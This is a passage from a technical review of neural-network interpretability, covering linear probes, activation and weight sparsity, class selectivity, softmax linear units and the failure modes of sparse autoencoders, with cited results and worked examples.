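Positions between the days on the circle are another example of readable but unused information. Engels and colleagues noticed that "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday, as if the circle represented time continuously. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found the same shifts in Llama-3.1-8B, but they were at most 6.3 degrees, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighboring days, and phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activations halfway to the next day changed the hour the model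 predicted by less than 0.02 hours. Moving them the same distance in a direction outside the circle, calculated from the difference between late and early times, changed it by one to two hours.

### Codes by magnitude

The circle still lies in a plane, but Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, found a code in small recurrent networks that has no separate linear subspace for each item. The networks had to memorize and repeat a sequence of symbols, and they stored the symbol at each position at a different scale.

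Similarly, one activation can store two random digits, a and b, as the decimal number h = 10a + b. A linear readout of h explains 99% of the variance of a but only 1% of the variance of b. A decoder that first identifies a and then subtracts 10a from h can read b exactly.

To test this causally, Csordás and colleagues learned the scale for each position and used it to replace individual symbols in the stored sequence. Networks with 48 or 64 hidden units learned only the magnitude code, but networks with 128 or more also had a linear subspace for each position. The counterexample comes from very small networks on an artificial task, but it shows that training can produce a code that the network uses and linear probes largely miss.

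### How flexible a readout can be

Using a more flexible readout can make a test of what the network uses meaningless. Causal abstraction, for example, tests whether a network implements an algorithm by mapping the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. Changing a variable through the map should change the network's output as the algorithm predicts. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the map can be any function, then under reasonable assumptions it can match any network to any algorithm.

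Activations usually still identify the input, so a flexible enough map can recover the input from them and compute any intermediate value the algorithm requires. The map then contains the algorithm, even if the network does not. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks guard against a similar problem in probing, but with such a map, even a successful intervention does not show that the network uses the algorithm.

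Most studies avoid this problem by using linear maps, as DAS does. Sutter and colleagues point out that the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require maps to be linear. The restriction relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks encode features linearly. Without that hypothesis, there is no principled way to trade off a map's accuracy against its complexity.

DiCarlo and Cox used linear readouts because the next cell can use linearly readable information directly. This reason only partly supports the restriction, since later layers can also use information that isn't linearly readable. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) notes that the many successes of linear readouts don't explain why deep non-linear networks should be readable this way, and proposes an explanation based on constraints in their architecture. The magnitude codes show that the hypothesis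 can't hold for every network. For a particular quantity, the best support for it is an intervention like the one on the Othello board, where simple changes along linear directions had the predicted effects.

### Variance is a poor guide to use

A feature can also be linearly readable and important, yet easy to overlook because it accounts for little of the representation's variance. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained networks to compute several features of the same input. The networks learned all of them, but features that were simple, learned early or common in the data took up a disproportionate share of the representation. A follow-up paper, *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), reports that training on the hard feature first narrows the gap between simple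 and hard features, though learning order doesn't fully explain it.

A low-variance feature can influence a network's answer as much as a high-variance one. For example, if an easy feature has variance 1 and a hard one has variance 0.01, output weights of 1 and 10, respectively, give them equal influence. But ridge probes and linear CKA favor high-variance patterns, so they can largely miss the hard feature.

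Removing the penalty creates the opposite risk. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, start from the fact that a ridge probe's weight on a principal direction is

weight = covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n).

A probe trained without a penalty (λ = 0) can put its largest weights on directions that barely vary. For example, a direction with variance 0.0001 and a chance covariance of 0.001 with the target gets a weight of 10 when λ = 0, but only 0.01 when λ/n = 0.1. The same penalty only reduces the weight of a direction with variance 1 and covariance 0.5 from 0.5 to 0.45.

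They tested such probes in a toy transformer that tracks the hidden state of a random process, and in Llama-2-7B, where the target was a person's year of birth. In Llama, they intervened by copying one person's value along the probe's direction into another person's activations. The intervention error measures how far the model's answer after this change was from the one it should have given.

| Method | Toy: prediction error | Toy: intervention error | Llama: prediction error | Llama: intervention error |
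|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe without penalty | 0.0001 | 0.214 | 0.07 | 13.7 |
| Ridge probe | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 0.25 | 7.1 |
| DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 0.69 | 6.4 |

The probe without a penalty predicts best in both models, but intervening along its direction in Llama gives the same error as not intervening. The ridge probe predicts worse, but intervening along its direction has most of the effect of using a direction found by distributed alignment search (DAS). Emneby and colleagues chose the ridge penalty using the intervention error, so they needed a causal test to find it.

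Testing on new data revealed the unpenalized probe's fault in Llama, where its error rose from 0.05 to 0.38, but not in the toy model. In the toy model, it still predicted about ten times better than the ridge probe on new data, yet had almost no causal effect. A good test score therefore doesn't guarantee that the network uses a probe's direction. Researchers also can't find the directions the network uses just by looking for those with the most variance. In Llama, the ridge probe's direction had a variance of 3.8, while the largest principal component, which had little weight in the probe, had a variance of 25,570.

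Even a direction that affects behavior can consist mostly of parts that don't. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) analyzed a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B while the model was instructed to answer factual questions falsely. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds the activations from a wide code in which few of the entries, called latents, are active at once. They ranked the latents by how closely each one's direction matched the probe's weights, and again by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to each one. The two top-100 lists shared 12 latents, compared with 0.6 expected by chance.

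They then subtracted selected latents' contributions from the activations, rather than replacing the activations with the autoencoder's full reconstruction, which can itself change behavior. Removing 16 latents that appeared on both lists flipped 13% of the answers, compared with 6% for 16 latents that only the probe weighted heavily and 1% for random ones. The gap was smaller, 12.2% against 8.5%, when they ranked latents on half of the statements and tested on the other half. Choosing latents by how active they were as well as how closely they matched the probe raised the share of flipped answers from 6.1% to 17.6%. A probe's largest weights can fall on latents that are rarely active, so the weights alone are a poor guide to what the model uses.

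## What accuracy costs when sparsity or selectivity is imposed during training

Kornblith and colleagues found that some of the loss functions that produced the sparsest features also gave the worst linear transfer, but those loss functions also changed class separation. To measure the drop in accuracy caused by sparsity itself, researchers have to set sparsity directly and compare otherwise identical networks. The size of the drop depends partly on how sparse a network becomes when training doesn't impose sparsity.

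### Sparsity without a penalty

A transformer, the architecture behind most language models, splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its attention layers move information between tokens, and its feedforward layers process each token separately. A feedforward layer maps the token's vector to a larger set of units, applies a non-linear function, and maps the result back to the original size. In *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, Li, You and colleagues (2022) counted how many of these units are non-zero when the function is a rectifier.

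T5-Base, a language model trained without a sparsity penalty, has 3,072 units in each of these layers. About 50% of them were active at initialization and 2.7% after training, or about 83 units per token. The average after training ranged from 1.1% in the sparsest layer to 12.0% in the densest. In ViT-B/16, an image transformer of the same width that was also trained without a sparsity penalty, 6.3% were active.

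Dead units do not explain these low averages. In the first layer of a trained T5, about 93.5% of units were active for fewer than 10% of tokens, but every unit was active for some, and 99% were active for more than 1%. Wider layers had more active units (L0) but a smaller share of them (L0/d), so a wider model is sparser by L0/d and less sparse by L0.

Li and colleagues also trained image transformers on random labels and on random pixels, and every layer still had fewer than 10% of its units active. When they supplied an endless stream of new random images with random labels, which no network could fit, some middle layers rose to between 10% and 20%, still far below the initial 50%. Sparsity can therefore appear when the labels are unrelated to the images, so sparsity alone does not show that a representation is useful.

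They suspect that the cause lies in how training starts. Suppose a layer's output is Σhᵢvᵢ, where hᵢ is a unit's activation and vᵢ is its vector of output weights, and the loss is half the squared distance from a target y. The slope of the loss with respect to an active hᵢ is

vᵢ · (Σⱼ hⱼvⱼ − y).

At initialization the output weights are random, with mean zero. Averaged over those weights, every term vanishes except hᵢ‖vᵢ‖², which is positive, so reducing hᵢ reduces the loss. An untrained unit only adds noise to the output, and training begins by reducing that noise. This argument covers only the first steps, because the weights soon come to depend on the targets.

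Li and colleagues then imposed sparsity by keeping only the k largest activations in each feedforward layer throughout training. The table compares an ordinary ViT on ImageNet with one where k is 128. Calibration error is the gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy.

| Measure (%) | Ordinary ViT | Top-128 ViT |
|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 74.85 | 74.83 |
| Accuracy after training with 40% random labels | 59.44 | 62.13 |
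| Accuracy after training with 80% random labels | 25.35 | 30.80 |
| Accuracy on images with Gaussian noise | 39.54 | 42.29 |
| Accuracy on images with impulse noise | 37.37 | 40.07 |
| Calibration error | 8.42 | 7.48 |

The limit barely reduces ordinary accuracy and helps with noise. But the limit is mild, since 128 units are 4.2% of the layer, not far below the 6.3% that a ViT reaches without a limit. Part of the gain with random labels may come from when training stopped. With 80% random labels, the ordinary network's test accuracy began to fall after about 45,000 steps, and stopping then would have narrowed the gap.

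With 2.7% of units active, a program could skip about 97% of the multiplications in the second half of a feedforward layer. In practice, limiting T5-11B to at most 128 active units cut the time per token by only about 10%, because current chips are built for dense arithmetic.

### Sparsifying language models after training

Most recent language models have no rectifiers. Their feedforward layers pass one set of numbers through a smooth function such as GELU and multiply the results by a second set, so the products are rarely exactly zero. Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, therefore set small activations to zero in trained models. They kept only as many of the largest activations as were needed to reach a chosen fraction p of the sum of absolute values. For activations of (5, 3, 1, 0.5, 0.5) and p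 = 0.8, the rule keeps the 5 and the 3, so 60% of the entries become zero.

Critical sparsity is the highest share of zeros at which a model keeps at least 99% of its original accuracy. For example, a model that originally averaged 70% must still average at least 69.3%. On nine benchmarks of reading, reasoning and factual knowledge, critical sparsity tended to rise with model size in the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. It also differed substantially between benchmarks, so a level that preserves average accuracy can still damage a particular skill.

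The 99% rule doesn't correct for guessing. On two-choice questions, it lets a model with 90% accuracy lose 0.9 of its 40 points above chance, and a model with 52% accuracy lose 0.52 of its 2 points. The rule is most lenient with weak models, so this probably doesn't explain why larger models tolerate more zeros.

The models tolerated the most zeros in the products inside the feedforward layer. But computing these products takes about two thirds of the layer's work, so a program saves much time only if it can predict which ones will be small. Zeroing small entries in the layer's inputs needs no predictor, and the models tolerated about as many zeros there as in the outputs of the smooth function.

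### Blocked gradients and scarce data

Forcing units to be inactive can make a network harder to train. A rectifier is flat wherever its output is zero, so a small change in an inactive unit's incoming weights doesn't affect the loss. For one input, the update to the weight from unit j to unit i is proportional to eᵢhⱼ, where hⱼ is unit j's activation and eᵢ is the error signal that unit i receives from later layers. If either unit is inactive, the update is zero.

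Lin, Memisevic and Konda (2015), in *How far can we go without convolution*, describe the result of sparse activation as a shortage of data. If a unit is off 80% of the time, its incoming weights learn from only 20% of the training inputs. On CIFAR-10, that is 10,000 of the 50,000 training images. If the unit sending it input is also active on 20% of the images, independently of the first, only about 2,000 images change the weight between them.

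Convolutional networks compensate by applying each weight to thousands of patches per image. Transformers similarly apply the same feedforward weights to every token, which may help explain how T5 learns with so few active units. Li and colleagues checked for dead units using 800 text samples containing 409,600 tokens. A unit active for 2.7% of those tokens would respond about 11,000 times.

A unit that is off for every input gets no updates to its incoming weights. When Lin and colleagues trained fully connected rectifier networks one layer at a time, most units in the higher layers became inactive for every input. To counter this, they put a small linear layer between two rectifier layers. The linear units are never switched off, so they pass error signals back for every input, while the rectifier layers remain sparse. On CIFAR-10, a network of this kind reached 56.84% accuracy, better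 than every pure rectifier network they compared it with.

This is only indirect evidence that blocked gradients were the problem, because the linear layer also reduces the number of weights. Between two layers of 1,000 units, for example, a linear layer of 100 units replaces a million weights with 200,000. Batch normalization, which standardizes each unit's inputs during training, improved accuracy by about the same amount.

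Glorot and colleagues had also tested whether blocked gradients hurt training, using softplus, log(1 + eˣ), a smooth version of the rectifier whose slope is never zero. If blocked gradients were a serious problem, softplus should have outperformed the rectifier. The table gives test errors without unsupervised pretraining.

| Dataset | Rectifier (%) | Softplus (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 1.43 | 1.77 |
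| CIFAR-10 photographs | 50.86 | 53.20 |
| NISTP characters | 32.64 | 35.48 |
| NORB toys | 16.40 | 17.68 |

On NORB, each step that made softplus sharper, and so closer to a rectifier, lowered the error. With pretraining, softplus was slightly better than the rectifier on two of the four datasets. Glorot and colleagues suggest that zeros do no harm as long as some units in each layer are active and can pass the gradient on. The results are compatible with Lin and colleagues' account, because the harm from zeros should depend on how many active paths remain.

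### How many zeros are too many

Glorot and colleagues trained 200 rectifier networks on MNIST with different penalties on the sum of absolute activations. Test errors were similar when between 70% and almost 85% of activations were zero, and rose beyond that.

This figure is not a general limit. The Top-128 ViT has about 96% zeros in its feedforward layers and no loss of accuracy, and Kuang and colleagues' Rectified LpJEPA features lost much accuracy on CIFAR-100 only beyond about 95%. A penalty on the sum of activations reduces both the number of active units and the size of their activations, while keeping the k largest activations does not change their sizes. Some of the accuracy loss in the MNIST trials may therefore come from shrinkage.

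Ramos, SaCouto and Wichert (2026), in *Binary Sparse Codes*, kept the number of active units fixed in a comparison of binary codes. Each of their codes has 1,024 bits, with exactly 16 on, so L0 is always 16. Their measure of sparsity is how evenly a code uses its bits over the whole dataset. If bit j accounts for a share qⱼ of all the firing, the measure is

H = −Σ qⱼ log qⱼ / log 1,024.

If the same 16 bits fire for every image, H is 0.4. If all the bits fire equally often, H is 1.

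Ramos and colleagues compared codes from four methods on 1,000 MNIST digits: Olshausen and Field's dictionary learning; an autoencoder trained by gradient descent; random projections; and Competitive Sparse Codes, in which small groups of units learn typical patterns with a Hebbian rule. One score was the average share of active bits that two images of the same digit have in common, minus the share for images of different digits. The autoencoder reached the highest scores, but mainly in versions with low H. Only Competitive Sparse Codes combined an H above 0.9 with a meaningful score. The researchers conclude that there is a trade-off between using the bits evenly and preserving the input's structure.

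Some of this trade-off comes from how the score is defined. A code that gives each digit its own 16 bits has a perfect score of 1, but it uses only 160 bits, so H is 0.73. For H to be 1, every bit must fire for one image in 64. A bit reserved for one digit then fires for only about 16% of that digit's images, so the score cannot exceed about 0.16. Such a code could still separate the digits completely if every bit were reserved for one digit, because images of different digits would share no bits.

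This may explain why another of their measures, the share of an image's nearest neighbors that show the same digit, did not follow the trade-off. It rose with H for most methods, and one version of Competitive Sparse Codes consistently scored higher than the raw pixels. Ramos and colleagues computed all the scores on the training images, so the results describe how codes arrange familiar inputs and do not show how sparsity affects the scores on new ones.

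### The class selectivity index

Units that respond mainly to one class, such as dogs, are easy to explain, and they are common in trained image networks. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, tested whether networks need them. They measured a unit's class selectivity as

SI = (μmax − μrest) / (μmax + μrest),

where μmax is the unit's mean activation for its preferred class and μrest is its mean activation for all the others. The index is 0 if every class gives the same mean and 1 if the unit responds to only one class. A unit with a mean of 6 for dogs and 2 for everything else scores 0.5. In a convolutional network, they counted each filter as one unit and first averaged its outputs over the image.

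Earlier researchers had mostly used ablation, in which they switched off units in a trained network and measured the loss of accuracy. Leavitt and Morcos describe their conflicting results:

- Morcos and colleagues (2018) found that networks with more selective units generalized worse, or no better, and Kanda and colleagues (2020) replicated this.
- Amjad and colleagues (2018) agreed when they switched off one unit at a time, but selectivity seemed beneficial when they switched off units cumulatively.
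- Zhou and colleagues (2018) found that removing selective units harmed particular classes, though not always the preferred one. Accuracy on other classes often rose enough to hide the damage.
- In language models, Dalvi and colleagues (2019) found that removing selective units did more harm than removing others. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) got mixed results from removing a well-known unit that responds to sentiment.

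Redundancy could explain some of the disagreement. If two units both detect dogs, removing either one changes little, even if the network needs at least one of them. Ablation also cannot show whether a network had to learn selective units, because the other units have already adapted to them.

### Training for and against selectivity

Leavitt and Morcos instead controlled selectivity during training. They minimized

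loss = cross-entropy − α · (mean SI),

where cross-entropy is the usual classification loss. A negative α discourages selectivity and a positive α encourages it. They averaged SI within each layer before averaging over layers, so that deeper layers with more units would not dominate, and left out the output layer, which has to be selective. They trained 20 networks from different random starting points for each setting.

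| Network and dataset | Change in mean selectivity | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 to 0.22 | Rises from 51.57% to 53.60% |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 to 0.12 | No significant change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | About 2.5 times lower | No change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | About 20 times lower | Falls by about 2% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 5 times lower | Falls by 0.5% |
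| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 10 times lower | Falls by about 1% |

Increasing selectivity lowered accuracy in all three networks. In ResNet18, even the smallest positive α tested significantly reduced accuracy, which fell to about 25% at α = 5. ResNet18's accuracy was 6% higher at α = −2 than at α = 2.

Raising selectivity reduced accuracy in all three networks, but lowering it improved accuracy in only one. The paper's title slightly overstates these results. The results do show that these networks can do without most of their class selectivity, which matters to anyone who treats selective units as evidence of a good representation. Leavitt and Morcos tested only convolutional image classifiers, so the result may not hold for other architectures or tasks.

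### Selectivity along other axes

A network could satisfy the penalty by spreading each class over several units. The earlier rotation example shows how. A code with one unit per class for four classes has a mean selectivity of 1. Rotating it with the matrix Q and adding ½ to every activation gives these codes:

| Class | Code |
|---|---|
| A | (1, 1, 1, 1) |
| B | (1, 0, 1, 0) |
| C | (1, 1, 0, 0) |
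| D | (1, 0, 0, 1) |

The first unit's selectivity is now 0. Each of the others responds equally to two classes, so μmax is 1, μrest is ⅓ and SI is 0.5. Mean selectivity has dropped to 0.375, but a linear readout can still recover every class exactly.

Leavitt and Morcos tested in two ways whether the penalty had only rotated the representation. They first compared networks with canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which ignores rotations and other invertible linear changes. If rotation were the only effect, penalized networks should have been as similar to ordinary networks as to one another. They were less similar to ordinary networks for every α below −0.1 in ResNet18 and for every value tested in ResNet20.

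The other check was to search for the weighted sums of activations with the highest class selectivity. The maximum fell as the penalty grew, so the penalty also reduced selectivity that was spread linearly across units. The maximum barely changed in the last two convolutional layers, however, which is to be expected because the output layer is linear and can only separate classes that are linearly separable. Units near a network's output can apparently become less selective while the classes remain linearly readable there.

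A unit can also be selective without being sparse. For example, a unit that fires for every image, with a mean activation of 9 for dogs and 1 for everything else, has a selectivity of 0.8. Training for selectivity could still have made units sparser, since a unit that stays silent for most images can easily get a high score. But Leavitt and Morcos found that most units were active for at least 80% of inputs at α = 0.7, where accuracy had already fallen significantly, so sparsity does not explain the loss of accuracy.

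### Softmax linear units

Leavitt and Morcos encouraged units to respond to one class. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) wanted each unit in a language model to respond to any one understandable feature of the text. Many units respond to several unrelated features. One explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a layer represents more features than it has units by spreading each feature over several units. The features would interfere with one another only occasionally, because few of them occur at the same time.

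To discourage this, Elhage and colleagues replaced GELU in the feedforward layers with

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x),

which multiplies each entry of x by its softmax weight. Softmax gives large entries most of the weight, so they suppress small ones. For example, SoLU turns (4, 1, 4, 1) into about (1.9, 0.02, 1.9, 0.02). It also favors vectors concentrated in one unit. The vectors (4, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2) have the same length, but SoLU keeps 95% of the first one's length and only 25% of the second's.

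Using SoLU seemed to make units much easier to interpret but reduced performance to that of a model 30% to 50% smaller, with larger models losing more. Elhage and colleagues then added a layer that normalized SoLU's output by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Performance returned to normal, with a remaining difference equivalent to a change of no more than 5% in model size for models of up to about 50 billion parameters.

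The repair may have worked by undoing part of SoLU's effect. Normalization ignores the overall size of a vector, so it can enlarge patterns that SoLU has suppressed:

| Input | After SoLU | After normalization |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) | (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58) |
| (1, 1, −1, −1) | (0.44, 0.44, −0.06, −0.06) | (1, 1, −1, −1) |

After SoLU, the largest entry of the concentrated pattern is nearly nine times that of the spread-out pattern. After normalization, it is less than twice as large, and the spread-out pattern is back to its original form. A researcher who looks only at the activations before normalization could easily overlook the spread-out pattern, although later layers receive it at full strength.

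Elhage and colleagues found signs of this in a unit that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right". Among about a thousand examples, weak activations were much more often unrelated to those words after normalization than before it. They sorted the examples informally, knowing which came from before normalization and which from after. They consider the recovery in performance circumstantial evidence for superposition, but normalization could also have helped by making training easier, which is why they first added it.

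Evaluators rated 60 units per model without knowing which model each unit came from. They spent one to two minutes on each unit, looking at text that activated it strongly, and marked it as interpretable if one rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. For models with 1 to 40 layers, about 35% of units were interpretable with GELU and 60% with SoLU. At 64 layers, the shares were 33% and 42%, a difference of about five units, which could be due to chance.

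In a 16-layer model, the normalization layer alone gave about half of the gain. Elhage and colleagues later became more doubtful about the test because it covers only strong activations, while the hidden features would appear in weak ones. A model could therefore improve its score without having more units that respond to a single feature.

### Sparse weights

Removing most of a network's connections is another way to make it easier to understand. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code and set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is non-zero. They also made activations mildly sparse, with about one in four non-zero. With so few connections per unit, the network is less able to spread a concept over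 many units.

Researchers tested sparse and dense models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit, the set of units and connections that can do the task with every other unit fixed at its average activation. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than in dense models with a similar loss on the training text. Removing a circuit's units from the full model severely harmed its performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

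The circuit for closing strings has only nine connections. One unit detects quotation marks, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention step copies the type to the end of the string. Another circuit measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that long lists would therefore dilute the signal and cause errors. Both the full model and dense models of similar ability made these errors.

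A sparse model needs many more weights in total, most of them zero, to reach the same loss as a dense one, and the comparison at equal loss does not show this. At a fixed total size, making the weights sparser gave simpler circuits but a higher loss. Making the model larger with the same number of non-zero weights gave simpler circuits and a lower loss. Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They describe such models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

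Weight sparsity also made activations sparser in the residual stream, the running vector for each token that every layer reads from and adds to. Its entries are rarely exactly zero, so Gao and colleagues measured how strongly a few large values dominated. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends the analysis to single weights and reports that a substantial share of the non-zero weights in weight-sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in dense models.

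## Sparse autoencoders: what sparse codes of a trained network keep and lose

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a sparse code for one layer's activations in an existing network, whereas a SoLU model or a weight-sparse transformer requires training a new one. The SAE does not change the network, so the network keeps its accuracy. But the code reconstructs the activations only approximately, so it may lose some of the information that a linear readout could recover from the original activations.

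### Encoder, decoder and penalty

An SAE's encoder turns an activation vector h into a code z, and its decoder turns z back into an approximation ĥ:

z = σ(W_enc(h − b_dec) + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec.

The code usually has many more entries than h, but σ sets most of them to zero. Each latent's column of W_dec is a direction in activation space, so ĥ is a weighted sum of a few directions plus a constant. Olshausen and Field described image patches in the same way. Their method searched for each patch's coefficients, whereas an SAE's encoder computes the coefficients in one step.

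Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, write the training loss as

‖h − ĥ‖² + λS(z),

sometimes with an extra term that keeps latents from going permanently silent. In an L1 SAE, σ is a rectifier and S is the sum of the latents' values. Training usually keeps every decoder direction at length 1, because otherwise it could lower the penalty by making the latents smaller and the directions longer. The penalty also shrinks the latents that remain active. If one direction is present with strength 5, the loss (5 − z)² + λz is lowest at z = 5 − λ/2, not at 5. Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, measured shrinkage of up to about 25% in an L1 SAE for the small language model Pythia 70M.

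A TopK SAE keeps only the k largest entries of its code, as the Top-128 image transformer did with its activations, so it needs no sparsity penalty. BatchTopK keeps k entries per token on average, which lets some tokens use more than others. JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold and penalizes L0 directly, using approximate gradients because L0 is a count and has no useful gradient.

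In each case the researcher chooses L0, either directly or by adjusting a penalty, so a low L0 is not evidence that the SAE's latents are good.

Chaudhry and colleagues report how much of the activations' variance TopK SAEs explain at different settings, and how many latents are dead.

| Network | Latents | L0 | Variance explained (%) | Dead latents (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 4,096 | 16 | 68.0 | 2.3 |
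| Pythia 70M | 4,096 | 32 | 76.0 | 13.9 |
| Pythia 70M | 4,096 | 128 | 90.4 | 12.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 131,072 | 32 | 50.5 | 88.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 131,072 | 64 | 58.0 | 80.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 131,072 | 128 | 65.6 | 80.3 |

They left out the extra loss terms that others use to revive dead latents, so these shares are probably higher than in normal practice. Their own remedy, which adapts the penalty to how active each latent is, left 39% to 55% of the Llama latents dead, but it explained only 20% of the variance at an L0 of about 32.

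### Inserting the reconstruction into the network

Squared error weights every direction in activation space equally, but the later layers may depend on some directions much more than others. To measure how reconstruction errors affect the network's predictions, researchers run text through the frozen network, replace each activation vector at the SAE's layer with its reconstruction before the later layers run, and record how much the next-token prediction loss rises. A rise from 3.0 to 3.2, for example, means that the geometric mean probability of the correct token falls by about 18%.

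Some studies compare this rise with the damage from replacing the activations with zeros. If zeroing them would raise the loss to 10, the SAE "recovers" (10 − 3.2)/(10 − 3.0), or 97%, of the loss. That sounds much better than an 18% drop in probability because zeroing the activations is such a poor baseline.

*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the insertion test on JumpReLU SAEs for the language model Qwen3-1.7B. Averaged over all layers, increasing L0 from 80 to 160 generally reduced the rise in loss but had only a limited effect on the variance explained. Each plotted curve has only these two points, so it shows the direction of the trade-off but not its shape.

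The loss also varied with the layer. SAEs for the residual stream and feedforward layers preserved most of the network's performance in the first two layers, did much worse in the next few, and then gradually improved. SAEs for attention outputs generally did worse, and those with 65,000 latents gave less stable results than those with 16,000 at the same L0.

### Absorption

Low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee that an SAE has learned the right latents. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found that SAEs recovered only 9% of the known features in synthetic data. This is partly because the training loss can favor a wrong set of latents over the right one.

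The sparsity objective causes some failures, such as absorption. Suppose a language model represents "starts with S" along a direction s and the word "short" along a perpendicular direction t. The activation for "sun" contains s, and the activation for "short" contains s + t. The table compares two codes that reconstruct both activations perfectly.

| | Clean code | Absorbed code |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of latent 1 | s | s |
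| Direction of latent 2 | t | s + t |
| Code for "sun" | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Code for "short" | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |

Because "short" always implies "starts with S", latent 2 can represent both features, which requires one fewer active latent and reconstructs the input equally well. An L1 penalty favors the same solution. With directions of length 1, the latent activations for "short" add up to 2 in the clean code and 1.41 in the absorbed one. To stay inactive on "short", latent 1 needs a negative encoder weight on t, but its decoder direction doesn't change. Chanin and colleagues give the example of a latent for cities in the USA that doesn't activate on New York and Detroit, which have their own latents.

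The first letter is still linearly readable from the absorbed code, because the two latents sum to 1 for both words. But anyone who uses latent 1 alone to detect "starts with S" will miss "short". If separate latents for 50 words have absorbed the feature, a readout needs those 50 plus latent 1 to recover it completely. Absorption therefore has little effect on a probe that reads the whole code, but it can greatly reduce the accuracy of a k-sparse probe, which is the kind people use to check whether single latents represent what they appear to.

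### Hedging and the choice of L0

Absorption gets worse as SAEs get wider, because wider SAEs have more latents for specific features. Narrow SAEs have a different fault, which Chanin and colleagues call feature hedging. Reconstruction error causes hedging, which can occur whenever features are correlated and the SAE has too few latents to represent them all.

In one of their examples, an SAE has a single latent for two perpendicular features, f₁ and f₂. The activation is f₁ alone for 30% of inputs, f₁ + f₂ for 10%, and zero for the rest. Ideally the latent would represent f₁ and ignore f₂. If the encoder and decoder share one direction of length 1, the squared errors are as follows.

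| Direction of the latent | Error on f₁ alone | Error on f₁ + f₂ | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 0.96 f₁ + 0.29 f₂ | 0.08 | 0.45 | 0.07 |

The SAE learns the mixed direction because squared error penalizes one large mistake more than several small ones. A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't prevent this, since the latent fires on the same inputs either way. When the two features tended to exclude each other, the latent took on a negative component of f₂ instead. An SAE with two latents learned the right directions when the features were merely correlated, but when f₂ never occurs without f₁, a second latent leads to absorption.

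To look for hedging in a real language model, Chanin and colleagues continued training SAEs for Gemma-2-2B with and without 64 added latents. If the old latents had contained parts of missing features, their directions should change along the directions of the new latents. This change was much larger in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer than in wider ones, but it appeared to some extent even in the widest, which had 65,536. The researchers subtracted the change expected along random directions, but this baseline may be too low, because new latents and ordinary training noise could both favor directions in which the activations vary a lot, and random directions do not. The trend with width is therefore more convincing evidence of hedging than the nonzero score of every SAE.

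A Matryoshka SAE trains nested sets of latents, each of which has to reconstruct the input without the latents outside it. This reduces absorption because the smallest set has to represent general features by itself. But that set is in effect a very narrow SAE, so hedging is worse in it. Chanin and colleagues were able to balance the two problems by changing the weights on the nested losses, but not to remove either.

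Even a wide enough SAE can mix features if its L0 is wrong. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) tests this on artificial data with a true L0 of 11. An SAE with L0 set to 11 learned the true features exactly. With L0 set to 5, every latent was a mixture of correlated features. With L0 set to 18, some latents were mixtures, but many were correct. In a smaller example with a true L0 of 2, setting the SAE's L0 to 1.8 was enough to cause mixing.

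Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model's activations, or whether a single number is appropriate. The toy results suggest that setting L0 too high is safer than setting it too low, which goes against the habit of preferring the sparsest code that reaches a given error.

### Massive activations

Variance explained is also a poor guide when a few activations are far larger than the rest. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied ten language models in which such massive activations occur. In the middle layers, between 70% and 99.9% of the variance lies along one direction, the first principal component (PC1). An SAE that reconstructs PC1 well gets a high score whatever it does with the rest. If w₁ is PC1's share of the variance and the error along PC1 is negligible, then

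share of all variance left unexplained = (1 − w₁) × share left unexplained outside PC1.

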